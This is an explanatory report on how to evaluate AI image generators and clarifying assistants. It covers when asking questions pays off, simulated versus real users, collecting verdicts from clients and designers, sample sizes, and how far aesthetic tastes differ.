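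A developer could fix this by subtracting a small penalty for each question. With eight hidden details, finding one is worth 1/8, or 0.125. If the penalty were 0.03, a question would be worth asking whenever it had more than a 24% chance of finding a detail (0.03/0.125). The right penalty depends on the person, and the developer could estimate it by observing when people abandon a conversation.

M R and colleagues also trained the assistant with simulated users who could stop answering at any moment, expecting it to learn to ask its most valuable questions first. They found no sign of a benefit. In tests with impatient users and a fixed limit on questions, this version recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users.

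### What people did with the trained assistant

In the human study, each of the 76 participants completed six rounds, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. In each round, they answered up to 15 questions about the photograph they were trying to match, and the generator then made one image. The last row of the table shows how much closer that image was to the photograph than one made from the participant's original prompt, measured by cosine similarity between image embeddings.

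| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Total time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in image similarity | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant achieved nearly twice the gain with a little over half as many answers. Rounds took about 18% less time, even though people read and wrote more words. The saving came entirely from giving fewer answers. When M R and colleagues compared rounds with the same number of answers, the difference was only two seconds and not statistically significant.

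People may have stopped sooner because they had already said what mattered, as the researchers suggest, or because the longer questions tired them. The study measured neither satisfaction nor mental effort, so it cannot separate these explanations. No one rated the images, either. The difference in similarity is statistically solid but very small on a scale with no fixed meaning, and it is unclear whether a client would notice it.

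The task was also easier than a real commission. Participants were copying a photograph that stayed on screen, with a bonus for matching it, so they could answer nearly every question by looking at it. Half of their opening prompts had at least 74 words, while the secretary's request for a logo had 15. If an assistant asked her what the walkers should be doing, she would have to decide before she could answer. The study is good evidence that training on simulated users can teach an assistant to draw out things people know but fail to mention. It doesn't show whether the same questions would help someone whose idea is still forming. It also didn't test the assistant's judgement about when to stop, because participants decided that themselves.

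### How far to trust simulated users

The patient simulated user answered every question, about eight per request on average, and the impatient one was designed to answer roughly two thirds of its allowance. People who could answer up to 15 questions answered three to five on average, depending on which assistant was asking. M R and colleagues propose that future simulated users should lose patience when they have little left to communicate, rather than on a fixed schedule.

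Impatience is only one difference between people and simulated users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks, always with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%. These simulated customers tended to give all their details at the start and to stay polite when things went wrong. Of the messages people sent, 29% were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Language models also gave the conversations higher ratings than people did.

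An agent tested this way looks better at clarifying than it is, because the simulated customer has already told it what it should have had to ask. But simulations can also make agents look worse. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulations overestimated agents on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated them on hard ones. The simulated users worked least well as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

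Customer service has definite goals, such as changing a flight, so the figures don't carry over to creative work. The gap there could well be larger, because clients have more to leave unsaid and more to change their minds about. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers trained copies of the same assistant against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained against a language model told to play a user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The copy trained against a model fitted to real people's chatbot messages won 58.1%. On a benchmark built from real conversations, the difference between these two copies was largest in creative writing, where the second copy met 12.9 percentage points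 more of the criteria.

Giving the role-playing model a variety of personalities improved results on the benchmark but didn't close the gap, and using a larger model for the role didn't help. Training models to imitate people isn't a reliable solution either. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, four models trained specifically to simulate users or sound human behaved less like real customers than most general-purpose models did, apparently because they struggled to follow instructions for a complex role. A simulated user that works for one task therefore needs to be checked again for another.

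M R and colleagues' simulated user was also a language model playing a role, but what the assistant learned from it did carry over to people, probably because the role was narrow. The model only had to answer questions about a fixed description, and the people in the study did almost the same thing with a photograph.

Simulated users are most useful to an evaluator for discarding bad policies cheaply. Suh and colleagues found that testing an assistant on simulated users it had never trained with exposed much of the weakness that people later revealed. Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. For creative work, some of these people should bring their own unfinished ideas.

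### Questions that waste time or steer the answer

To check afterwards whether a question was worth asking, the system can make the result twice, with and without the secretary's answer, and have her pick the better one without knowing which is which. If she has no preference, the answer added nothing. This sometimes happens even with a sensible question, because the answer may only confirm what the system would have done anyway. But if her answers rarely make a difference over many requests, the policy is leading the system to ask about things that don't matter.

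Leading questions are harder to detect, because the answer does change the result. "Should the mountain have snow on it?" may lead to snow on a logo whose owner had pictured a green hill. The form of a question may also matter. In M R and colleagues' study, the untrained assistant asked more yes-or-no and either-or questions, and people hedged more when answering it, with phrases such as "I think maybe gothic revival". A client with a half-formed idea doesn't have a photograph to check answers against, as the participants did.

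Training an assistant against a simulated user with a fixed description does not discourage leading questions, because if the description has no snow in it, the simulated user will say so however suggestively the assistant asks. Random assignment can reveal the effect of leading questions, just as it reveals anchoring on first drafts. An evaluator can randomly assign some people to be asked whether the mountain should have snow and others to be asked what it should look like, then compare how often snow appears in each group's final logos.

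### Asking or assuming

Every policy leaves some things unasked, and the system has to fill them in. *T2I-Copilot* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two image generators were asked for an astronaut with a flag patch. Without asking which flag, one drew an American flag and the other a Chinese one. The paper's own system lists each unclear element with a question. The user or a language model answers it, and the list records the choice, such as a plain white plate for a cupcake. A three-level setting controls how freely the system adds details. This suits creative work because the same person may want the system to follow instructions strictly for a logo but add surprises to a party invitation.

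Developers publish general rules for how their models should handle unclear requests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for interpreting requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and for asking when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time, it favours finding a way to ask while continuing to work, or making choices that are clear and reversible. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, allows a model to make a safe guess when a request is unclear, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. It requires more caution when an agent's misunderstanding could have irreversible effects.

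Both sets of rules follow the logic of the value of information by reserving interruptions for cases where a wrong guess would have serious consequences. Neither sets a numerical threshold, so an evaluator has to choose one for each kind of work, for instance by asking clients how many questions they would answer to avoid a second draft.

Stating an assumption is often a good compromise. A note under the draft such as "I've assumed that the logo will be printed in full colour" takes the secretary a few seconds to read, and she only has to reply if the assumption is wrong. She might overlook the note, though, so the system should still ask about the thread before anyone embroiders the caps.

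## Collecting verdicts from clients and professional designers

Two image generators have each made a poster for a hiking club's beginners' walk, and the evaluator has to find out which did better. The club's secretary knows what she wanted the poster to do. A professional designer can see that the date on one poster will be unreadable from across the street. A newcomer to the town who thinks of hikers as athletes can say whether either poster makes him want to come. If the evaluator asks all three which poster is better and counts the votes, the total will mix judgments of intent, craft and effect.

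### Who can judge what

The requester is the person to ask about intent, because anyone else has to guess. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests AI agents that carry out computer tasks for simulated people, gives a rough idea of how far off such guesses can be. Each simulated person had a full description of what they needed and rated the result from 1 to 5. Two human annotators rated the same results from the conversation and the final answer, without looking at the original task. Each annotator gave the same rating as the simulated person only about 37% of the time, and the simulated person's ratings separated successes from failures better than the annotators' did. The 37% figure doesn't carry over to creative work such as posters, because the tasks weren't creative and the language model playing the simulated people may use a five-point scale differently from humans.

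Outside raters may also disagree because they imagine different requesters. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), people judged how relevant various texts were to a search query and wrote down what they thought the searcher needed. On one medical query, their agreement was close to random. Some texts that counted as irrelevant under one reading of a query were perfectly relevant under another. Evaluators of creative work can likewise ask raters to write down what they think the requester needs. If one designer writes that the poster should recruit beginners and another that it should impress the regional hiking federation, they disagree about the brief, and the evaluator can ask the secretary which is right.

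Professional designers are better placed than clients to judge craft and usability. The small business owners in *Expanding the Generative AI Design Space through Structured Prompting and Multimodal Interfaces* (2025) knew their brands well but had no formal design training. They often complained that AI-made advertisements looked generic and didn't reflect their brand. An owner can notice these problems without being able to tell whether the lettering will print clearly.

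A poster's effect depends on its audience, whose reactions can surprise both clients and designers. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Generated Ads* that AI-written advertisements kept their persuasive advantage even among people who recognised them as AI-made. For the walk, the evaluator could put each poster on a random half of the town's noticeboards, give each poster its own sign-up code, and count the beginners who register.

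### Asking about intent

Hegemann and colleagues asked people, "Overall, how well does the design align with your idea?" Asking "Is this a good poster?" would invite a client to judge it as a designer would. After answering, participants saw the key features they had listed beforehand and rated how well the design represented each one. This order keeps the list from influencing the overall verdict. Ratings of single features varied about a third more than overall ratings, so a design can get a respectable overall score even when a feature is missing altogether.

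A design can also fail by following the brief too literally. *DesignTaste* (2026), which compares AI designs with award-winning work, has its judge assess whether a design is a "purposeful, plausible response to the core subject, audience, and use". The scoring instructions tell the judge to treat the brief as context and to accept metaphor, humour or abstraction in response to it. Plausibility is a sensible standard there because the briefs are reconstructions and the judge has no client to ask. When the client is available, the evaluator can ask her instead.

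| Who answers | Instead of | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Requester, comparing two results | Which poster is better? | Which poster is closer to what you meant, including anything you didn't write down? |
| Requester, rating one result | How good is this poster? | How close is this to what you wanted it to be and do? |
| Requester, deciding | Are you happy with it? | If the printer needed the file now, would you send this one, ask for changes or start again? |
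| Requester, explaining | Any comments? | What did you want that is missing? What is here that you didn't want? |
| Designer | Do you like it? | Can people read the date from three metres away? What would you fix before printing? |
| Member of the audience | Is this a good poster? | Who do you think this walk is for? Would you go? |

Briefs change during the work, so the evaluator should specify whether "what you meant" refers to what the secretary wanted at the start or what she wants now, and ask about both if the difference matters.

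It helps to describe what the numbers on a rating scale mean. *BannerAgency* (2025) gives a banner 5 for brand identity if it clearly matches the brand, 3 if it has noticeable inconsistencies such as the wrong colours, and 1 if it looks generic or disconnected from the brand. For the secretary's question, 5 might mean "this is what I meant", 3 "the idea is right, but something important is wrong", and 1 "this looks like a poster for another club".

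### Choosing, rating, using and paying

In a blind pairwise comparison, the evaluator hides which system made each result and randomises which one appears on the left. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers compared graphic designs from four image generators this way. They first saw the request alone for up to 20 seconds, then chose between two designs at a time with the request still in view. The standard in their instructions was work that "a brand would actually post, print, or ship".

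People often set different thresholds when making absolute judgements, and asking them to choose between two images avoids this problem. The same ten designers also flagged images containing things outside the scope of the request. The share of images flagged as having a major problem of this kind ranged from 3% to 26% across designers, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the designers' different thresholds. A strict designer and a lenient one may still pick the same image from a pair. But a choice doesn't show whether either image is acceptable, so the evaluator should follow it with the question about sending the file to the printer.

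Rating or comparing results separately on each criterion can show why one lost. This works best when each question has only one meaning. Zhu and colleagues asked designers about typography in two ways and measured their agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. The average correlation between two designers was 0.224 when they judged whether the requested words appeared correctly and 0.119 when they judged the typographic craft. Different designers answered the two questions, about different requests, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, an evaluator who asked only about "typography" would not know whether a low score meant a spelling mistake or an unattractive font.

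Asking the requester to accept, revise or reject a result is closer to the decision she has to make, but her answer depends on her circumstances. A secretary whose print shop closes in an hour will accept a poster that she would have sent back if she had more time. The evaluator should therefore give everyone the same deadline. The evaluator should also define "revise", for example as changes that would take less than an hour. A written reason makes the answer much more useful, because "revise" can cover both a wrong date and a slightly dull green.

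How much people edit a result shows what they do with it, which may differ from what they say about it. But edit counts can mislead. Correcting "July" to "June" changes only two letters but can make a poster usable, while someone may recolour the whole sky just for fun. People also tend to abandon hopeless results without editing them, so the worst system could appear to need the fewest edits. A better measure is the time until the person has a version they would use, with abandoned results counted as failures. The person can also mark each change as a correction or a new idea.

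Evaluators can also ask which output people would rather use. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (Ren, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on projects with up to 24 deliverables, such as images, documents and slides. Professional designers compared complete sets made for the same brief and chose which they would rather hand to the client, with ties allowed. Two of the agents, OpenDesign and JarvisHub, used the same language model. OpenDesign did better on eight of nine automatic measures, including aesthetics (82.3 against 80.2), but its preference score, estimated with a Bradley–Terry model, was 21.8, against 49.1 for JarvisHub.

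The scoring formula probably explains this. Ren and colleagues multiplied each quality score by the share of requested files the agent delivered, which was 95.2% for OpenDesign and 87.6% for JarvisHub. Dividing by those shares gives aesthetics scores of about 86 for OpenDesign and 92 for JarvisHub, and JarvisHub also leads on the other three quality measures. The designers seem to have given more weight to the quality of the delivered work, and less to missing files, than the formula does. But they were predicting what a client would accept, and a real client who needed one of the missing files might well have chosen differently.

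Willingness to pay measures the difference between two results in money, but people asked for a price tend to anchor on amounts of money, as the gamblers in Slovic's review did. They can also exaggerate a hypothetical price because they won't have to pay it. To encourage a truthful answer, the evaluator can give the secretary £20, ask for the most she would pay for each poster, and then pick one poster and a price at random. If the price is no higher than her limit, she buys the poster at that price. Otherwise she keeps the money. She does best by stating her true limit, since a lower one could lose her a poster she wanted and a higher one could make her overpay. People's budgets differ, so these prices are most useful for comparing two results with the same buyer.

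Psychologists who study creativity often use the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Singla, Ravichander and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-Creativity*, describe it as an alternative to scoring separate dimensions of creativity, in which experts in the field give a single overall rating. In Amabile's procedure, the experts work independently, see the pieces in different random orders and rate them against one another, without a definition of creativity from the researcher. If they largely agree, the researcher uses their average rating as the measure. This suits a question such as which of 30 short stories is the most creative. Agreement among experts is the wrong test of intent, though, because the secretary's verdict can be right even if every expert disagrees with it.

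### The Human Creativity Benchmark

The Human Creativity Benchmark, published by Hopkins and colleagues in June 2026, combines blind choices, rating scales and written reasons. Its 28 professionals came from 13 countries through Contra, a network of independent creatives. They judged work in five domains: website landing pages, desktop applications, advertising images, brand images and product videos. The requests came from three stages of a project. In ideation, the professional is looking for a promising direction. In mockup, the model develops a chosen direction, and in refinement, it makes specific edits to a nearly finished design.

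Four models answered each request. A professional compared their outputs in all six pairs, chose the one they preferred in each, and explained what had influenced their choices. They then rated every output from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal. Hopkins and colleagues count 5,940 pairwise choices, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written comments, or about 15,000 judgements, on 93 requests. The appendix lists only 3,174 pairwise choices in the public data files, so anyone reanalysing the data should first check what the files contain.

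To measure how far the professionals agreed, the researchers used Kendall's W. If *m* people each rank *n* items, *Rᵢ* is the sum of the ranks that item *i* receives, and *R̄* is the average of those sums, then

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²/(m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking and 0 when all items have the same rank sum. Suppose five designers rank four posters, and the rank sums are 8, 11, 14 and 17. Their average is 12.5, and the squared differences from it add up to 45, so W is 12 × 45/(25 × 60) = 0.36.

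That is less agreement than it may seem. Five people ranking at random would have a W of about 0.2 on average, because some posters would get more high ranks by luck. W is easier to interpret when converted to the average rank correlation between two raters, (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of raters. This correlation averages 0 for random rankings. The table gives it for two of the domains, assuming five raters in each.

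| Stage | Advertising images: W | Average correlation | Landing pages: W | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 0.345 | 0.18 | 0.484 | 0.36 |
| Mockup | 0.436 | 0.30 | 0.293 | 0.12 |
| Refinement | 0.549 | 0.44 | 0.333 | 0.17 |

The professionals agreed more about advertising images as the work neared completion. Their comments turned to things they could check, with mentions of typography rising from 3% in ideation to about 34% in refinement. Agreement on landing pages fell. In ideation, Claude Opus 4.6 won 80% of its comparisons and GPT-5.3 Codex only 25%, so the professionals were agreeing about large differences. By refinement, all four models produced workable pages, with average ratings between 3.9 and 4.4, and the professionals increasingly explained their choices by personal taste. Low agreement may therefore mean that the candidates were close in quality, even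 if the judges' standards hadn't changed. An evaluator should check the ratings before concluding that the professionals have different ideas of good work.

The professionals agreed more on prompt adherence than on visual appeal. Similarly, the designers in Zhu and colleagues' study generally agreed more on fidelity to a description than on aesthetic criteria. The two findings are only partly independent, because both groups came from the same network and the papers share two authors.

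The separate scales sometimes reveal differences that an overall score would hide. When refining advertising images, Seedream 4.5 and Gemini 3 Image had almost the same average for prompt adherence (4.00 and 4.03) but differed by almost a point on visual appeal (3.90 and 2.97). Across the refinement stage, however, usability and visual appeal correlated at 0.818, so many of the professionals may have been giving much the same overall impression on both scales. The benchmark put the scales on separate screens, but this evidently doesn't prevent the problem. Having different people rate usability and appeal would be a stronger safeguard.

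Hopkins and colleagues report that no model led all three stages in any domain. In product videos, Veo 3.1 led the first stage, Kling 3.0 Pro the second and Grok Imagine the third. Veo was good at inventing scenes but tended to add new elements when asked for a specific edit, and its average score for prompt adherence fell from 3.81 in ideation to 2.78 in refinement. Organisations should therefore test a tool at the stage where they plan to use it.

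The finding depends on how the researchers count wins, though. At the ideation stage for brand images, GPT Image 1.5 won 63% of its pairwise comparisons and Gemini 3 Image won 49%. In another table, Gemini leads at all three stages, including ideation, where it leads by 38% to 33%. The figures in that table add up to 100% for each stage, so they appear to be shares of first places. Gemini could have had the most first places while losing most of its comparisons if some professionals ranked its images first and others ranked them low. First places matter more to a client who sees four options and keeps one, while the share of comparisons won is a better measure of how safe a model is when it delivers only one result.

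The benchmark is better evidence of how professionals judge than of which model is best. The paper reports five evaluators per domain, but it had 28 evaluators across five domains, so some domains must have had more. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the small group limits statistical significance, and that they didn't generate several results per request to measure how much each model's output varies. The raters hadn't written the requests, so they couldn't judge whether a result matched what the requester meant. All the authors work at Contra, which supplied the raters and may have an interest in showing that professional judgement matters.

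### When the client does the judging

In *Creativity in the Age of AI*, Fu, Bin and colleagues (2024) had 36 designers make social media advertisements for a research group's new website, working for 25 minutes with an image generator and 25 minutes without one. Five members of the research group, which was the client, then judged the 105 usable advertisements without knowing how the designers had made them. The paper calls these judges experts, but their expertise was in the organisation being advertised.

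Each judge rated how far they agreed that a design "effectively represents" the organisation, on a seven-point scale. Designs made with and without AI did not differ significantly on this question (p = 0.225) or on visual appeal. The AI-supported designs scored higher for creativity (3.91 against 3.46) and weirdness (4.26 against 3.46), so AI would have looked like a clear improvement if the evaluator had asked only about creativity. A study of this size could miss a modest difference, so the two sets may not have represented the organisation equally well. The results also may not hold for current image generators, which have improved a great deal since 2024.

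The judges' comments show what insiders can add. One judge found an image of an adult's hand on a child "immediately disturbing", an important objection for an organisation whose advertisements feature children. The judges also predicted how well each advertisement would perform in a campaign, and their predictions did not differ significantly between the two sets. These predictions were guesses about other people's reactions, and Fu and colleagues planned to test them by running the advertisements and counting clicks.

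Someone using a generator for a client has both their own idea of the picture and the client's brief to satisfy. Canossa, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Creativity*, measured how well images matched each. Working with a commercial art studio, they gave 25 students 30 minutes to make a "Brutalist medieval castle in disarray" with Midjourney, a brief the studio uses when recruiting designers. Three of the studio's artists rated each final image for visual appeal and for how closely it fulfilled the brief, without knowing who had made it. The students rated how close their own image came to what they had imagined.

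Students with more visual literacy, meaning experience and knowledge of visual design, made images that fulfilled the brief better (p = 0.009). Visual literacy made no detectable difference to visual appeal or to how close the students felt they had come to their own idea. Knowledge of AI and experience with prompts predicted none of the three ratings. The result fits the idea that a generator can make an image attractive, but the user still has to understand the assignment. The link between visual literacy and fulfilling the brief needs replication, because Canossa and colleagues ran nine such tests, and a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. The students' average rating for closeness to their own idea was 3.62 out of 5, while the artists' average for fulfilling the brief was 2.94. This gap may mean that designers can make exactly what they imagined and still misread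 the client, but it is only suggestive because different people used the two scales.

### How many verdicts are enough

Suppose the evaluator asks requesters which of two generators' results is closer to what they meant. If the generators are equally good, each should win about half the time, and the evaluator would like to detect a true preference of 60%. The number of independent verdicts needed is

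n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))/(0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference between equally good generators to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it really is 60%. Detecting a smaller preference takes many more verdicts, about 782 for a preference of 55%.

Verdicts from the same person are not independent. Someone who likes the loose watercolours that one generator tends to produce will probably choose them again and again. The remedy is to multiply the number of verdicts by the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives for students taught in groups:

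design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here *m* is the number of verdicts per person and *ρ* is the correlation between verdicts from the same person. If each person gives ten verdicts and the correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8. The evaluator then needs about 544 verdicts (194 × 2.8) from 55 people.

| Verdicts per person | Verdicts needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 |
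| 5 | 350 | 70 |
| 10 | 544 | 55 |
| 30 | 1,320 | 44 |

Asking each person for 30 verdicts instead of ten more than doubles the total number of verdicts but reduces the number of people needed by only 11. With a correlation of 0.2, the study needs at least 39 people, however many verdicts each one gives. In education, most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.2. Tastes in design could be more consistent than that, so it is worth estimating the correlation from a small pilot.

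The same arithmetic applies to published results. In the Human Creativity Benchmark, Veo 3.1 won 63.9% of its ideation comparisons with Kling 3.0 Pro, which fits 23 wins out of 36. Even if all 36 verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be about ±16 percentage points, so the two models could be equally good. The real uncertainty is larger because each professional gave several of those verdicts.

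Allowing ties also increases the number of verdicts needed if the evaluator analyses only the decided comparisons. If a fifth of verdicts are ties, the evaluator needs 680 verdicts to get 544 decided ones. At two minutes per verdict and $90 an hour, roughly the rate Zhu and colleagues paid their designers, 680 verdicts would take about 23 hours and cost about $2,000, excluding the cost of recruiting 68 people.

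The briefs have to vary as well. If all 68 people judged results for the same ten briefs, the study's findings would be precise for those ten and much less certain for any others. A study of intent requires requesters to judge results for their own briefs, so each new person also adds new briefs.

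## Measuring how far tastes differ and predicting one person's

Two designers compare a quiet watercolour poster for the hiking club with a bold graphic one and choose differently. They may have different tastes. They may have read the brief differently, with one picturing nervous beginners and the other commuters who would walk past a quiet poster. Or one of them may have been undecided and would choose the other poster tomorrow. The evaluator needs to know which explanation is right. A fuller brief can bring different readings together, and a model can learn someone's taste from earlier choices, but no model can reliably predict a person's choice if it changes from one day to the next.

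### Telling the sources of disagreement apart

Suppose designers who see only the secretary's request agree on 62% of pairs of posters, and agreement rises to 70% after they read a full account of the poster's purpose and audience. The 8-point rise comes from the designers reading the brief in the same way. A week later, they judge the same pairs again with the same account and repeat 80% of their choices. Two people with identical tastes would agree with each other about as often as each agrees with herself, so the gap between 70% and 80% reflects differences in taste. The other 20 points of disagreement come from designers' inconsistency in their own choices. Without the second round, the evaluator couldn't tell how much of the 30% disagreement was due to taste.

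Psychologists have used repeated judgements in this way to study beauty. *Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) challenged the common claim that people largely agree about which faces are attractive. The usual evidence was a high Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable a group's average ratings are. But a large group's averages can be reliable even if its members barely agree. When 80 people's ratings correlate with one another at only 0.10, alpha is still 0.90. A low correlation between people doesn't prove that taste is private either, because each person's ratings might correlate no better with their own ratings a week later.

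Hönekopp therefore ran three experiments in which people rated every face twice, a week apart, and divided the variation in the ratings into parts. Differences between the faces' average ratings reflect shared taste. If someone rates a face higher than other people do on both occasions, that is private taste, and if she does so only once, it counts as error. With *V* for variance, the private share of the stable variation is

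private share = V(person × face)/(V(person × face) + V(face))

In the first experiment, the two variances were 0.69 and 0.72, so the private share was 0.69/(0.69 + 0.72) = 0.49. In the other two experiments, it was 0.56 and 0.44. These figures exclude some people's tendency to rate everything higher than others do. Counting that tendency as taste too raises the private share to between 0.57 and 0.65.

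*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) applied the same method to 100 abstract paintings and 100 faces. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* applied it to recorded voices. The table gives the correlations between ratings.

| | Same person, twice | Two different people | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (Hönekopp) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.31–0.43 | 44–56% |
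| Faces (Leder and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.48–0.58 | 36% |
| Abstract paintings (Leder and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.19–0.21 | 74% |
| Voices (*Appreciation of singing and speaking voices*) | 0.49 | | 59–75% |

People were only a little less consistent with themselves about paintings than about faces, but they agreed with one another far less. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) also found that people shared more of their taste in faces and landscapes than in paintings and architecture, although they were about equally consistent in all four. Logos and posters are human-made too, so private taste probably matters a good deal for them. But they also show recognisable things, and *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* describes earlier work in which people agreed more about real-world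 images than abstract ones, perhaps because different people associate similar things with real-world images. Private taste may therefore matter less for a poster than for an abstract painting.

Leder and colleagues also asked half of their participants to rate everything as other people would. This lowered the private share from 36% to 27% for faces, and from 74% to 68% for paintings. People evidently have only a weak common idea of which paintings others like. A designer who tries to judge a picture for "most people" may likewise give an answer that is largely particular to that designer.

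The private share also depends on what people are comparing. It rose to 84% when Hönekopp reanalysed only the faces with middling average ratings, and fell to 35% with only the most and least attractive faces. Private variation was almost the same in both sets, but shared variation was nearly ten times as large among the most and least attractive faces. As generators stop producing obviously bad results, disagreement will therefore look more like a matter of taste, even if nobody's taste has changed. This may have happened with the landing pages in the Human Creativity Benchmark.

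Few studies have had people judge the same AI-made images twice, and the two described here were not mainly about taste. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some images again after six months. The weighted kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 means identical ratings. Most ratings that changed moved by only one level. The paper suggests that the annotator had become more critical of errors in how the images represented their subjects, which would be a change of standard rather than random choice. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), three evaluators each repeated three judgements, and eight of the nine stayed the same. With so few repeats, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to almost 100%.

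Published figures can also overstate how consistent people are. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, a large twin study, left out anyone whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5, but an evaluator can't leave out inconsistent clients. In the study of voices, the correlation for individual listeners ranged from −0.13 to 0.78.

### Twenty designers and 600 pairs of screens

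DesignPref, which Peng and colleagues published in November 2025, measures disagreement among professional designers by having all of them judge the same pairs of mobile app screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code for four versions of a screen from each of 100 descriptions, which gave six pairs per description and 600 in all. Twenty designers, each with at least a year of professional experience, judged every pair. They chose one screen as "better" or "much better" than the other and could not call a tie.

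Two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time on average. Krippendorff's alpha adjusts this figure for the agreement that would occur by chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement/disagreement expected by chance

The designers disagreed 37.6% of the time, and people choosing at random would disagree 50% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.376/0.5 = 0.248. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. When the strength of the preference also has to match, alpha falls to 0.104. One designer chose the milder "better" for 6% of pairs and another for 99.5%, so one designer's "much better" doesn't mean the same as another's.

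Agreement was 72% for forms, but only 54–57% for login screens, media players, camera screens and pages of terms. Forms have a clear structure and an obvious main action, so it is probably easier to see when one works better than another.

To find out why designers disagreed, the researchers selected 106 pairs on which the designers had split 55–45 or closer. Thirteen of the designers explained their choice on each pair, and GPT-5 grouped the 1,378 explanations into themes. Some preferred calm screens with few options, while others wanted more information in one view. Some found light, neutral colours trustworthy, while others thought dark or saturated ones looked more premium. Some found large photographs warm, while others wanted a plainer layout that kept attention on the task. Designers also disagreed about whether a screen should have a single prominent button or show more of the app's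 features.

Some of these disagreements may be about the brief rather than taste. A single large button suits someone opening a camera app for the first time, while a full set of controls suits a keen photographer. The designers might have agreed more often if they had known who the app was for, but DesignPref has no client who could tell them.

Inconsistency probably contributed too. The task took about 90 minutes, or nine seconds per pair, and the researchers noticed that designers sometimes changed their answers while deciding. The explanations don't show how firm the choices were, because designers could see those choices as they wrote, and people can give reasons even for choices they never made. The researchers could have measured consistency on the most contested pairs by hiding the earlier choices and asking designers to choose again before explaining them.

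### The ceiling for a model that gives everyone the same answer

A score such as "this poster is better" can't be right for everyone when people disagree. A consensus predictor, meaning a model that gives everyone the same answer, has an agreement ceiling: the highest accuracy it could reach, given how the judges split. Suppose a share *p* of designers prefers A to B. Two designers picked at random both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so

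agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A consensus predictor does best by siding with the majority, which makes its accuracy

ceiling = max(p, 1 − p)

| Split between A and B | Agreement between two designers | Ceiling for a consensus predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60–40 | 52% | 60% |
| 75–25 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 100–0 | 100% | 100% |

The average agreement over many pairs doesn't determine the average ceiling. If designers split 75–25 on every pair, agreement is 62.5% and the ceiling is 75%. If they are unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest, agreement is still 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%, but the ceiling drops to 62.5% because the predictor can do no better than guess on three quarters of the pairs.

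These cases are the two extremes, so for an average agreement *a*, the ceiling lies between *a* and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. For DesignPref's agreement of 0.624, that is between 62.4% and 74.9%. The true figure must be below the upper limit, because some types of screen caused much more disagreement than others. Anyone with the individual votes can calculate the ceiling directly by averaging the majority's share over all pairs. With 20 judges, this average is about two percentage points too high for predicting new designers, because each judge's own vote counts towards the majority.

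Peng and colleagues tested how well several models predicted each designer's choices on pairs the models had not seen. UIClip is a version of CLIP for judging screens.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 57.70% |
| GPT-5, eight examples with all designers' average verdicts | 57.62% |
| GPT-5, eight examples with the designer's own verdicts | 58.89% |
| UIClip, trained on 7,200 choices by all designers | 57.45% |
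| UIClip, trained on 360 choices by a mixture of designers | 56.73% |
| UIClip, trained on 360 choices by the designer in question | 60.16% |

A designer's own choices were clearly more useful per choice than other people's. With a twentieth of the data, the personal model was 2.7 points more accurate than the model trained on everyone. That gap is about 65 of the 2,400 test judgements, and it could be noticeably different with other screens, because the judgements all concern the same 120 pairs of screens. However, the model trained on everyone was better at predicting the exact strength of preference, at 41% against 34%.

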